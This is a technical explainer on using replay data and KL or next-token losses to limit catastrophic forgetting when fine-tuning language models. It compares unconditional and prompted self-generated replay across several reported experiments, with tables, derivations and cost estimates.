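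A KL loss also preserves the original model's mistakes. A trainer can combine it with next-token loss. *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy* (2026) applies next-token loss to the ordinary tokens in replayed examples. It applies a KL loss from an earlier copy of the model to the sensitive tokens, to avoid directly teaching the model private details.

Replay can also use old prompts without old answers if the original model acts as the teacher. In on-policy distillation, a model samples its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each token. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned school mathematics this way from a specialist teacher. Adding coding prompts, with the original model as their teacher, improved five of eight scores outside the new task and lowered the score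 on the new task by 0.18 points. The score on a mathematics competition rose by 6.67 points to 67.5, higher than the scores of both the original model and the specialist.

### The Verilog experiment

Marek and colleagues compared the two losses by fine-tuning a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. In each example, the model had to write code from a description. They measured learning by next-token accuracy on held-out Verilog, and forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

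A Llama model fine-tuned without replay learned Verilog but lost general knowledge. The replay text came either from the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, a different model, or from the Llama model itself, prompted with only its beginning-of-text token. Adding a forward KL loss from the original model on the replay text almost entirely removed the forgetting, and the OLMo text worked as well as the self-generated text. Using next-token loss on the OLMo text instead caused more forgetting than using no replay.

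Marek and colleagues think that next-token loss gave the model a second new distribution to learn on top of Verilog, and that gradient noise explains the remaining difference between the losses on self-generated text. This fits their earlier experiment with a 205-million-parameter model, where the replay text was either the model's real pretraining data or its own samples. The model forgot least with KL loss and only slightly more with next-token loss.

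Substitute text with next-token loss does not always do harm. Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with 1,000 examples each. They replayed public web text with next-token loss. In some runs they added a KL penalty with weight β, but this was reverse KL from the original model and they computed it on the new-task data. These are averages over all the models and tasks, in points:

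| Replay texts per new example | β | Forgetting | New-task gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Forgetting is the average drop on six general benchmarks, and the gain is the increase in similarity to the reference answers. Adding one replay text per example removed about two-thirds of the forgetting and almost none of the gain, and adding seven did little better. Replay and the KL penalty worked better together than either did alone, probably because the penalty covers the new prompts and replay covers other text. Raising β to 0.01 removed the remaining forgetting but also about two-fifths of the gain.

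The two studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why next-token replay helped in one and hurt in the other. One plausible reason is the length of training. Riemer and colleagues' models trained on 1,000 examples, far fewer than in the Verilog run, so they had less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of the substitute text. They also forgot a great deal without replay, so even a rough substitute for the original data could help. When the original training data are unavailable, KL is the safer choice, and next-token loss on a substitute corpus needs checking against a run without replay.

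λ can safely be set higher with KL than with next-token loss on substitute text. A large λ with KL can slow learning of the new task, but it pulls the model only towards the original, whereas a large λ with next-token loss trains it mainly on someone else's corpus.

### The cost of keeping the original model

Next-token loss can be computed from the text alone, but KL also requires the original model's predictions. The direct way to get them is to keep a second, frozen copy of the model in memory, which takes about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. The frozen copy takes much less memory than the model in training because it needs no gradients or optimiser data, but keeping both can still require more memory than is available. Bansal and Sanghavi had to leave out a comparison with a penalty on weight changes because it required two copies of their 8-billion-parameter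 model.

The frozen copy also has to process each replay text. Riemer and colleagues estimate that applying a KL penalty to all the training data takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, assuming that the backward pass takes as much as the forward pass. Under the more common estimate that it takes twice as much, the figure is 1.33. Applying the penalty only to a small replay batch takes less computation. If that batch is a quarter the size of the new-task batch, training on it adds 25% to the computation and the frozen copy adds only about another 8%.

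LoRA removes the memory problem, because switching off its small addition to the weights recovers the original model. Riemer and colleagues say the second forward pass adds little computation. But the two versions produce different internal values from the first modified layer onwards, so a straightforward implementation has to run most of the network twice.

If the replay texts are fixed in advance, the trainer can compute the original model's predictions once and then unload the model. *GeRe* (2025) includes a version of this, using stored outputs on a fixed set of general texts as the KL targets. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the full distribution takes 256 kilobytes per position, or about 154 gigabytes for 600,000 tokens of replay text. Thede and colleagues decided against KL because of this storage requirement, and their own method stores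 a single number per text.

Storing only the k most probable tokens at each position is a practical compromise. With k = 50 and six bytes for each token's identity and probability, the same 600,000 tokens take about 180 megabytes. However, the stored values don't include how the original model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. If the trainer rescales the top 50 probabilities to add up to one, the target also becomes slightly more confident than the original model was. Keeping the leftover probability as one extra entry avoids that distortion, although the probabilities of individual rare tokens can still drift.

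## Generating old-style data without a prompt

A trainer who has a model's weights but not its training data can have the model write the replay text itself. In *unconditional sampling*, the model gets no prompt beyond the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a text, and continues from there. Bansal and Sanghavi call the result context-free synthetic data. The procedure is short:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the original model the BOS token and nothing else.
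2. Sample the next token at temperature 1, which means using the model's probabilities as they are, without sharpening or flattening them. Add the token to the text and repeat until the model ends the text or reaches a length limit.
3. Start again from the BOS token with fresh random numbers, as many times as the replay set needs.
4. Mix the samples into the fine-tuning data and apply next-token loss to every token in them. The new-task examples still count only their answer tokens.

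Some models have no separate BOS token. For OLMo-1B, Bansal and Sanghavi instead used the end-of-text token, which also comes just before a new document. One of the resulting texts opens with a passage on how the coronavirus pandemic changed people's lives.

Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time. But it happens only once, and the original model doesn't have to stay in memory afterwards. Bansal and Sanghavi's best OLMo run used about 200,000 samples and trained on at most 512 tokens of each, or up to about 100 million tokens in total.

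### Why the samples estimate forward KL

Recall that the forward KL from the original model is the average of ln p_θ*(x) minus the average of ln p_θ(x), over texts x that the original model writes, and that training can change only the second average. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

−ln p_θ(x) = Σ −ln p_θ(token t of x | BOS and tokens 1 to t − 1)

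This is the next-token loss summed over the whole text, including the first token after BOS, so step 4 masks nothing. Averaged over many samples, the loss equals the forward KL plus a constant, the entropy of the original model. The estimate is unbiased, but it can be far off when there are few samples.

Real training departs from this in two ways. First, training code usually divides the loss by a number of tokens. Dividing by all the tokens in a large batch is roughly equivalent to changing λ, but averaging within each text first gives the tokens in short texts too much weight. Second, and more importantly, training limits the length of each text. If the limit is 512 tokens, the loss estimates the KL over only the first 512 tokens and does not directly constrain what the model does thousands of tokens into a conversation.

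### Truncation and temperature

The derivation also assumes that the samples follow the original model's exact probabilities. Bansal and Sanghavi, however, sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, drops the rest, and rescales the kept probabilities to add up to 1. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, the first three add up to 0.97, so the sampler drops the fourth and uses about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07 for the others.

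If q is the distribution over texts that this sampler produces, next-token loss on the samples estimates KL(q ‖ p_θ) plus a constant. This loss is lowest when p_θ matches q, not the original model, so with enough training the fourth token's probability would approach zero. The difference is small at each position but adds up over a text. If truncation removes 3% of the probability at each position, a 500-token text sampled without truncation will contain about 15 tokens that the truncated sampler could not have chosen, and the chance that it contains none is about one in four million.

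People truncate anyway because sampling one very unlikely token can degrade the rest of a text. A trainer who wants an unbiased estimate can set top-p to 1. Training with a KL loss on the original model's full next-token probabilities also restores the right target at each position, although the contexts still come from q.

It is unclear how much this bias matters in practice. Bansal and Sanghavi did not vary top-p, but they did vary the temperature, which distorts the probabilities in a similar way. A temperature of 0.6, for example, changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. In the OLMo experiment, temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 gave old-task averages between 26.9 and 27.4, with no clear trend, and mathematics scores between 25.5% and 26.5%.

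Always choosing the most probable token seems to make self-generated text less useful for training. Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-QAT*, used such text for a related problem. They stored the numbers in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at lower precision, which damages it, and then trained the damaged model on the text to match the original's predictions. They started each text from a random token. When they always took the most probable next token, the model repeated itself, and the repaired model averaged 60.6 on eight commonsense tests, compared with 62.9 with ordinary sampling and 66.2 for the original.

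Low temperatures may also make the outcome less predictable. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. Before each new set, the model generated 300 replay texts from a special starting token. In one comparison, average final accuracy was 21.2% with replay texts generated at temperature 0.7 and 20.8% at 1.5, but the standard deviation between training seeds was 7.9 points at 0.7 and 2.1 at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low-temperature samples cluster around a few kinds of text, so the result depends on whether those happen to be useful. However, each temperature had only three seeds, and the larger spread comes mostly from one run that reached 30.3%.

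### Teaching OLMo mathematics

Bansal and Sanghavi's first test used OLMo-1B, which had little mathematics in its pretraining. They fine-tuned it on MetaMathQA, a set of about 400,000 elementary mathematics questions with worked solutions, and measured the new skill on GSM8K, a test of school word problems. The old-task average combines four scores: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, the exam questions of AGIEval, and an average over eight commonsense tests. The table gives the two scores that changed most and the overall average.

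| Training | Commonsense | BIG-Bench Hard | Old-task average | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 50.35 | 25.56 | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.89 | 11.49 | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| With unconditional samples | 46.96 | 23.19 | 28.24 | 29.34 |
| With the model's answers to the task's own prompts | 42.97 | 14.77 | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| With real pretraining text | 46.67 | 10.69 | 24.73 | 15.09 |
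| LoRA | 48.41 | 21.87 | 28.18 | 20.17 |
| Penalty on squared weight change | 47.43 | 18.92 | 27.28 | 28.43 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 45.53 | 19.64 | 26.78 | 14.56 |

Training with unconditional samples prevented about four-fifths of the drop in the old-task average and barely lowered the GSM8K score. The average understates the damage from plain fine-tuning because it includes MMLU, where the original model's score could not fall much. That score was 24.4, about the same as guessing among four options. On the commonsense tests and BIG-Bench Hard together, scores fell 11.8 points with plain fine-tuning and 2.9 points with unconditional samples.

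The original model's answers to the task's own prompts did badly because it solves fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems, so most of its answers to similar questions are probably wrong. The fine-tuning data then pair the same question with both a correct solution and an incorrect one.

The only other method that kept most of both abilities was the penalty on weight change, which scored about one point lower on each measure. That gap is too small to rank the two. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 29% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The old-task average also rose and fell by nearly a point as the amount of replay text increased, which looks like noise. The table shows replay at its best amount, 50% of the new-task data, so part of its lead may be luck. The competing methods were also tuned and reported at their best settings.

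### Teaching a reasoning model medicine

The second test used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned it for about 1,000 steps on MedReason, a set of 32,682 medical questions with reasoning and answers. They measured its medical ability on three benchmarks, and its earlier abilities on AIME and MATH (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (science).

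| Training | Medical average | AIME | MATH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 41.6 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| With unconditional samples | 52.5 | 51.7 | 84.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| With the model's answers to the task's own prompts | 46.9 | 40.0 | 82.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| LoRA | 47.0 | 34.2 | 82.0 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
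| Averaging old and new weights | 51.9 | 40.0 | 83.2 | 44.7 | 43.9 |

The AIME percentages come from four attempts at each of 30 problems. The original model got 54 of the 120 answers right, the plainly fine-tuned model 43, and the model trained with unconditional samples 62. Each score would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points if the attempts were independent, but attempts at the same problem are not. The gap between 43 and 62 is probably real, but the rise from 54 to 62 is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

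The original model answered 97 of 198 GPQA questions correctly. Plain fine-tuning lost 11 of those correct answers, and unconditional samples recovered only two of them. The LiveCodeBench score did not fall under plain fine-tuning, so there was no loss for the samples to prevent. The evidence that unconditional samples preserved reasoning in this model therefore comes mainly from mathematics, and mostly from 30 problems.

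A more surprising result is that the model learned more medicine with the samples than without them. Bansal and Sanghavi's explanation is that medical questions require a model to notice and correct its own mistakes, and that plain fine-tuning weakens this habit while adding medical knowledge. They counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in answers to the medical questions, as a rough measure of self-correction:

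| Training | "Wait" per answer | Length relative to the original model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 4.89 | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.37 | 58% |
| With unconditional samples | 4.22 | 84% |
| With the model's answers to the task's own prompts | 3.38 | 86% |
| LoRA | 3.11 | 79% |
| Averaging old and new weights | 3.75 | 78% |

The counts fit the explanation, since the two methods with the most self-corrections after training also had the best medical scores. But under plain fine-tuning, the count fell mostly because answers got shorter. Relative to length, "Wait" became only 17% less common. The count also doesn't separate useful corrections from hesitations that change nothing.

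Weight averaging did nearly as well as unconditional samples at a different setting, with a medical average of 52.7 and an AIME score of 49.2. Both of Bansal and Sanghavi's tests involve a single round of fine-tuning on one dataset, and they acknowledge that two models is a small number.

### Does self-generated text beat real text?

Marek and colleagues found that self-generated text worked about as well as real training data. Their simplest experiment used the two-million-parameter transformer that learned to add, reverse, sort and then add modulo 1000. Each problem was a short string of tokens. For example, 347 + 589 was written as the word "add", the digits of both numbers, and the answer 0936. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled problems and answers for the earlier tasks from it. Replaying these samples eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.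 By the fourth task, the model generating the addition examples had itself retained addition by training on generated examples, and accuracy still held up. However, the samples were nearly indistinguishable from the real data, and web text is much harder to imitate than these short problems.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary language modelling. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text. They set λ to 10 and used a low learning rate. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the new text well, but its loss on FineWeb-Edu rose. A KL loss on replay text caused the least forgetting, and it made little difference whether the text came from FineWeb-Edu or from the model.

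Both experiments began each text with a token identifying its dataset instead of a plain BOS token. After a shared BOS token, the model would also have to predict which dataset the text would come from, and forward KL over all texts would penalise changes in that prediction as well as changes in ability. For example, if a model that used to write only general text now writes mathematics half the time, the forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per text, even if its general text is as good as before. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this adds little to the loss, but it would make it harder to compare runs that forget very little.

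In Bansal and Sanghavi's OLMo experiment, by contrast, self-generated text was clearly better than real text. Part of the disagreement comes from Marek and colleagues measuring loss on pretraining text, while Bansal and Sanghavi measured accuracy on tests. The gap in how well OLMo kept its old abilities came mainly from BIG-Bench Hard, where the model has to write out an answer that the scoring program can find. Real web text may have done less to keep the model answering in a usable format.

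Liu and colleagues got a similarly uneven result. When they repaired their low-precision LLaMA model with C4, a large collection of web text, it averaged 61.5 on the commonsense tests, compared with 62.9 for text sampled from the model. Nearly all of the difference comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where the score was 61.7 with C4 and 70.9 with sampled text. On the other seven tests, the averages were 61.5 and 61.8. Two versions of WikiText, which comes only from Wikipedia, gave lower averages, 58.1 and 58.5. Liu and colleagues say the model overfits to WikiText because it does not cover everything the model saw in pretraining.

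The training also differed. Bansal and Sanghavi mixed equal numbers of new examples and real texts under next-token loss, while Marek and colleagues used separate replay batches with a tenfold weight. OLMo's pretraining data are more varied than FineWeb-Edu, so a sample of them may give noisier gradients. These differences don't fully explain why real text lowered OLMo's GSM8K score much more than the same number of self-generated texts did. If the real documents were longer, they would have taken up more of the loss. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens would test this explanation.

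In all of these experiments, self-generated text did about as well as real text or better, so for a trainer without the original data, the disagreement matters less than it might seem.

### What a chat model writes after BOS

Even an instruction-tuned model can produce text other than conversation when given only the BOS token. When Marek and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the first three samples were the beginning of a paper on a medical trial, a passage about the origins of Cinderella, and a Python program.

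The likely reason is the way trainers apply the loss. In pretraining, BOS comes before a web page, an article or a program, and the model learns to predict all of it. In instruction tuning, BOS comes before chat-format markers, the user's message and the answer, but trainers usually compute the loss only on the answer. The model therefore never learns to produce a user's message after BOS, and its predictions at that point stay close to those from pretraining. Once the first few words look like a web page, the model continues the page.

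Some later training can still show up in the samples. One text from R1-Distill-Llama-8B begins like a librarian's note about the imprint on a book, then breaks off with "Wait, let me". Bansal and Sanghavi report that the word "Wait" often appears in samples this model generates without a prompt. This may be how the samples helped preserve self-correction in the medical experiment.

Web-like text contains few examples of a chat model's refusals, tone, answer format or tool calls. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the Llama model on three tests of science and general knowledge. Web-like text should protect that knowledge fairly well, but their result does not show that the model would still refuse a dangerous request. A trainer can get a first impression of what the samples cover by reading a few hundred and counting how many contain code, other languages, or anything resembling a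 conversation.

A comparison by Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, suggests how much this gap can cost a specialised model. They compressed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to four-bit numbers, which lowered its average on two mathematics competitions and a programming test by 3.6 points. They then trained the compressed model to match the original's next-token probabilities on equal amounts of different data:

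| Training text | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| The original fine-tuning data | 64% |
| The original model's answers to its RL prompts | 53% |
| Text generated from the BOS token | 31% |
| Random tokens | 2% |

Text generated from the BOS token helped, but less than text about the skills in question did. The differences are small in absolute terms, with only 1.2 points between the first and third rows.

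### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

Even a behaviour that does appear in unconditional text may be too rare to turn up in the replay set. If a fraction f of samples contain it, the chance that at least one of n independent samples does is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a behaviour appears in 1 of 10,000 samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in 5,000 samples is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 samples. A single example is unlikely to do much to preserve the behaviour, and getting twenty examples on average takes 200,000 samples, roughly the number in Bansal and Sanghavi's best OLMo run. With truncated sampling, the behaviour may appear less often than the model's full probabilities imply. If it always begins with a token that top-p removes, it will never appear.

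How often a behaviour appears in the samples is only weakly related to its importance. A model might rarely write Welsh after a BOS token and still have many Welsh-speaking users. Generating more text is an inefficient way to cover a rare behaviour, because nearly all of the extra samples will lack it.

The memorisation experiments by Zhang and colleagues are an extreme case of thin coverage. One dataset has 10,000 random pairs of short codes, divided into 100 sets. By the last set, 300 samples with one pair each can include at most 3% of the 9,900 earlier pairs. Replay alone raised final accuracy on all the pairs from 1.0% to 4.2%. It raised accuracy more on invented facts (from 1.4% to 7.5%) and real ones (from 1.3% to 12.5%), and worked better still when combined with other methods.

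These samples also left out most of what the model knew before. Every training text began with the special starting token, so the model learned to follow that token with questions and answers like those in the new sets. After training on all 100 sets of invented or real facts, the model's average score on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell from 69.4% to about 13%, even with replay and a penalty on weight changes. The high learning rate and long training probably contributed, but replay could do little to preserve general abilities that the replayed text did not use.

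An ability can sometimes survive without appearing in the replay text, because abilities share weights. When Xin and colleagues repaired their compressed model using only programming data, it scored 71.0 and 62.0 on the two mathematics competitions, compared with 71.7 and 62.0 when they used both programming and mathematics data. This is encouraging, but it does not show that web-like text will protect a chat model's rarer habits, because compression adds small errors throughout a network, while fine-tuning repeatedly pushes the weights towards one task.

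## Generating data from prompts

In prompted replay, the trainer chooses several thousand prompts before fine-tuning, puts each one in the model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's), and samples an answer from the original model. The trainer then trains on these prompt-answer pairs alongside the new examples, applying next-token loss or forward KL only to the answer tokens in the pairs.

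### Splitting the KL into prompts and answers

Let x be a prompt and y an answer. A model's probability for the pair is p(x) × p(y | x), so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum of two parts, and the KL divergence splits the same way:

KL over pairs = KL(p_θ*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) + average over x from p_θ* of KL(p_θ*(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x))

We call these the prompt term and the answer term. Unconditional sampling estimates their sum. Prompted replay drops the prompt term and averages the answer term over the trainer's prompts instead of prompts sampled from the original model.

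A chat model loses little when the prompt term goes, because that term measures changes in how the model would write the user's messages, and users write those themselves. The choice of prompts matters more. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request 95% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers this to 50%. On such a request, the KL between the old and new choice to refuse or comply is:

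0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49 nats

If one in 10,000 of the model's own samples contains such a request, the change adds about 0.00005 nats to the average, which will barely affect training. If the trainer makes these requests 5% of the replay prompts, the same change adds 0.025 nats, 500 times as much.

How often a model brings up a subject unprompted is a poor guide to how well it handles that subject. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) tested sixteen models by giving them neutral openings such as "Actually," without a chat template. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics in more than half of their outputs and about law in fewer than 0.2%, yet they aren't necessarily worse than other models on law benchmarks. A trainer who wants to preserve a model's legal answers can generate the data by asking it legal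 questions.

The drawback is that the loss only measures behaviours that the prompts call for. If the replay set contains no dangerous requests, the model could stop refusing such requests entirely without changing the loss.

### Changing the text and keeping the loss

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, tested how much the choice of text matters. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers about facts from engineering documents or biomedical articles. To preserve prior behaviour, they added forward KL from the original model with a weight of 0.25, and changed only the text on which they computed it. The prompted version used each model's own answers to 9,600 general instructions. These are average changes in points over the six combinations of model and subject:

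| Text used for the KL | IFEval | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval+ (code) | Forgetting | New-task gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −30.5 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new task's answers | −43.3 | −12.7 | −23.7 | −21.4 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unconditional samples | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −15.9 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Own answers to general prompts | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

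Forgetting is the average decline on these four tests and MMLU, with any improvement counted as zero. In all six combinations, prompted replay led to less forgetting than replaying the same number of tokens from unconditional samples.

Much of the damage without replay came from answers becoming short. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. One fine-tuned model, asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the scoring program could not parse rose from 6% to 45%. MMLU scores fell by only 0.4 points, but Shi and colleagues computed them from the probabilities of the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything.

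This may be why unconditional samples did so well in the Verilog experiment, where Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on science and general knowledge. Performance on these seems to suffer less from a change in how the model answers.

The comparison favours prompted replay in two ways. Shi and colleagues tuned the KL weight for prompted replay, so unconditional samples might have done better with a larger weight. They also divided the prompts equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation, which are close to the abilities they tested. The experiment therefore shows how well prompted replay works when the trainer knows which abilities to preserve. They did not test safety behaviour or long documents, and they did not choose the prompts to cover either.

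### Finding the prompts

If the behaviour to preserve is a known earlier task, the model can write more examples like the old ones. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, did this while training Llama-2-7B on five tasks in turn, including question answering, summarisation and translation:

1. Show the pretrained model two examples from an earlier task and have it write another question and answer.
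2. Discard that answer and have the latest fine-tuned model write a new one.
3. Group the results by similarity and keep those nearest the centre of each group.

The first step uses the pretrained model because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The second step matters because the pretrained model's answers are unreliable and do not reflect what the latest model has learned.

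The synthetic set for each task was a tenth the size of its original training data. After all five tasks, the average score for overlap with reference answers was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 when replaying a tenth of the real data, and 52.2 when replaying the synthetic examples. Training on all five tasks at once gave 53.1. The third step, selecting examples, added little, and choosing them at random sometimes worked better.

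This method still needs a few examples to imitate, although new examples of the same task worked about as well as ones from the training data. It was less successful at preserving general knowledge. When Huang and colleagues further fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions, its MMLU score fell from 41.0 to 34.1 without replay and to 37.1 with synthetic examples.

A chat model can also write prompts without any examples. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, give the model only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user message. They then add the markers that open the assistant's turn, and the same model answers. Generating three million pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 206 GPU-hours, or about 40 GPU-minutes per 10,000 pairs.

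Marek and colleagues doubted that chat models trained with masked prompts could write user messages reliably. Xu and colleagues found that these models can, and suggest that they retain an implicit memory of the instructions.

Such samples can resemble the original data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 13B by prompting it with the markers that open a user's turn, then compared them with the model's published fine-tuning data. Many were close in meaning to a training example. One was an arithmetic question with the same numbers and correct answer as the original but different wrong options.

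In effect, Magpie samples unconditionally within the chat format, so rare requests stay rare. More than half of the prompts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct were requests for information, and fewer than 1% of the pairs were potentially harmful. A set of 10,000 pairs would have fewer than 100 potentially harmful ones, and perhaps far fewer refusals. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, can steer the model towards a chosen subject or language. Xu and colleagues used one to generate mathematics, code, translation and Chinese prompts. They also made longer conversations by adding another user marker after each answer, though the smaller model sometimes failed to keep to the user's role.

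### How well template-written prompts work

In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) tried to reconstruct the distribution of instructions that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had been trained on. They generated 100,000 prompts from its template. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote three answers to every prompt and scored all nine, and the best went into the replay set. The final training mix was 83% replay and 17% medical questions.

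The original model averaged 39.0 on four general benchmarks. After training with the reconstructed data, it averaged 39.2, compared with 35.9 to 38.8 when the replay data came from one of eight public instruction datasets. A simpler version of the reconstructed data, with one unfiltered Llama answer per prompt, gave an average of 38.8, the same as the best public dataset. The extra answers and judging added only about 0.4 points.

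This is weak evidence about forgetting, because Ding and Wang did not report a run without replay or any score on the medical task. The learning rate was so low (one millionth) that the model might have forgotten little even without replay, and it may not have learned much medicine with nearly five replay examples for each new one.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Talking to Yourself*. They trained five chat models on 10,000 examples from five language tasks, mixed with 10,000 prompt-response pairs that the model being trained had written itself. The Llama 3 and Qwen models generated their pairs with Magpie. Magpie did not work well with the Llama 2 models, so the researchers asked them to write questions about everyday life and then answer them.

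Across five models, five general benchmarks and two kinds of training (full fine-tuning and LoRA), these self-dialogues gave the best result in 40 of 50 cases. However, "best" means better than the other ways of fine-tuning, not as good as the original model. Some of the LoRA results show the difference:

| Model and test | Original | New tasks only | With UltraChat | With self-dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
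| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 75.8 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, IFEval | 61.1 | 46.2 | 62.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 74.1 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 22.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, IFEval | 44.6 | 3.6 | 28.5 | 28.7 |

UltraChat is a public set of synthetic conversations. Self-dialogues preserved almost all of Qwen's scores, but Llama-2-7B still lost more than a third of its instruction-following score. Poor coverage may be part of the reason, since questions about everyday life rarely ask for an answer in a strict format.

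Whether the self-dialogues covered mathematics made surprisingly little difference to mathematics scores. Only about 5% of Llama-3-8B's self-dialogues involved mathematics, logic or code. When Sun and colleagues removed them all and kept the amount of replay the same, the GSM8K score was 73.7, compared with 74.2 before. The result for Qwen was similar. They conclude that much of the loss comes from learning the style of the new data, and that any text in the model's own style counteracts it. The shortened answers in Shi and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. But it may not extend to refusals, where the behaviour at risk is the choice to answer or decline.

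A 1:1 mix of self-dialogues and new examples worked best for Llama-3-8B. More self-dialogues generally improved GSM8K scores, but performance on the new tasks dropped sharply above 1.25 self-dialogues per new example.

### The original model should write the answers

Prompts can come from anywhere, but answers that the model didn't write train it towards the behaviour of whatever produced them. When Shi and colleagues used next-token loss on the answers that came with their prompt collection, models forgot 7.5 points on average, compared with 3.1 when each model's own answers replaced them. With the collection's answers, one model lost 18 points on MMLU in one of its two subjects, though it had lost almost none without replay. Huang and colleagues also found that replaying real questions worked better after the latest model had rewritten the answers.

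A stronger model's answers are not necessarily better for this purpose. Llama-3-8B scored 74.2 on GSM8K when Sun and colleagues trained it with its own dialogues, 72.8 with dialogues from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 62.4 with dialogues from Qwen2.5-7B. The other models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from the answers. In another run, even with GSM8K's own training questions and answers as replay data, GSM8K accuracy fell sharply at first and had not fully recovered by the end.

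Removing broken or repetitive answers from the replay set seems sensible, but selecting the best of several answers changes the target from the earlier model to an improved version of it. The improvement may be welcome, but it should count as another new task when measuring what changed.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the choice of loss made little difference when the model was trained on the original model's own answers. Forgetting was 2.4 points with KL loss and 3.1 with next-token loss. A trainer who is short of memory can therefore save the answers and use next-token loss, which doesn't require a frozen copy of the model.

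### Why not use the new task's prompts?

Bansal and Sanghavi got poor results when they had the original model answer the prompts already in the new training data. They point out that adding these answers trains the model toward different outputs for the same input.

Suppose the original model solves a certain mathematics problem 2% of the time, while the new data always give the correct solution. If training puts weight 1 on the new answer and weight λ on the old model's answers, the total loss for that prompt is lowest when:

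p(correct) = (1 + λ × 0.02)/(1 + λ)

A model that minimises this loss answers correctly 51% of the time with λ = 1 and 80% of the time with λ = 0.25. A larger model or longer training does not help, because a model has only one distribution over answers to a given prompt. Using KL instead of next-token loss does not help either, because the same distribution minimises both. When the old answers belong to other prompts, a model with enough capacity can fit both the old and the new.

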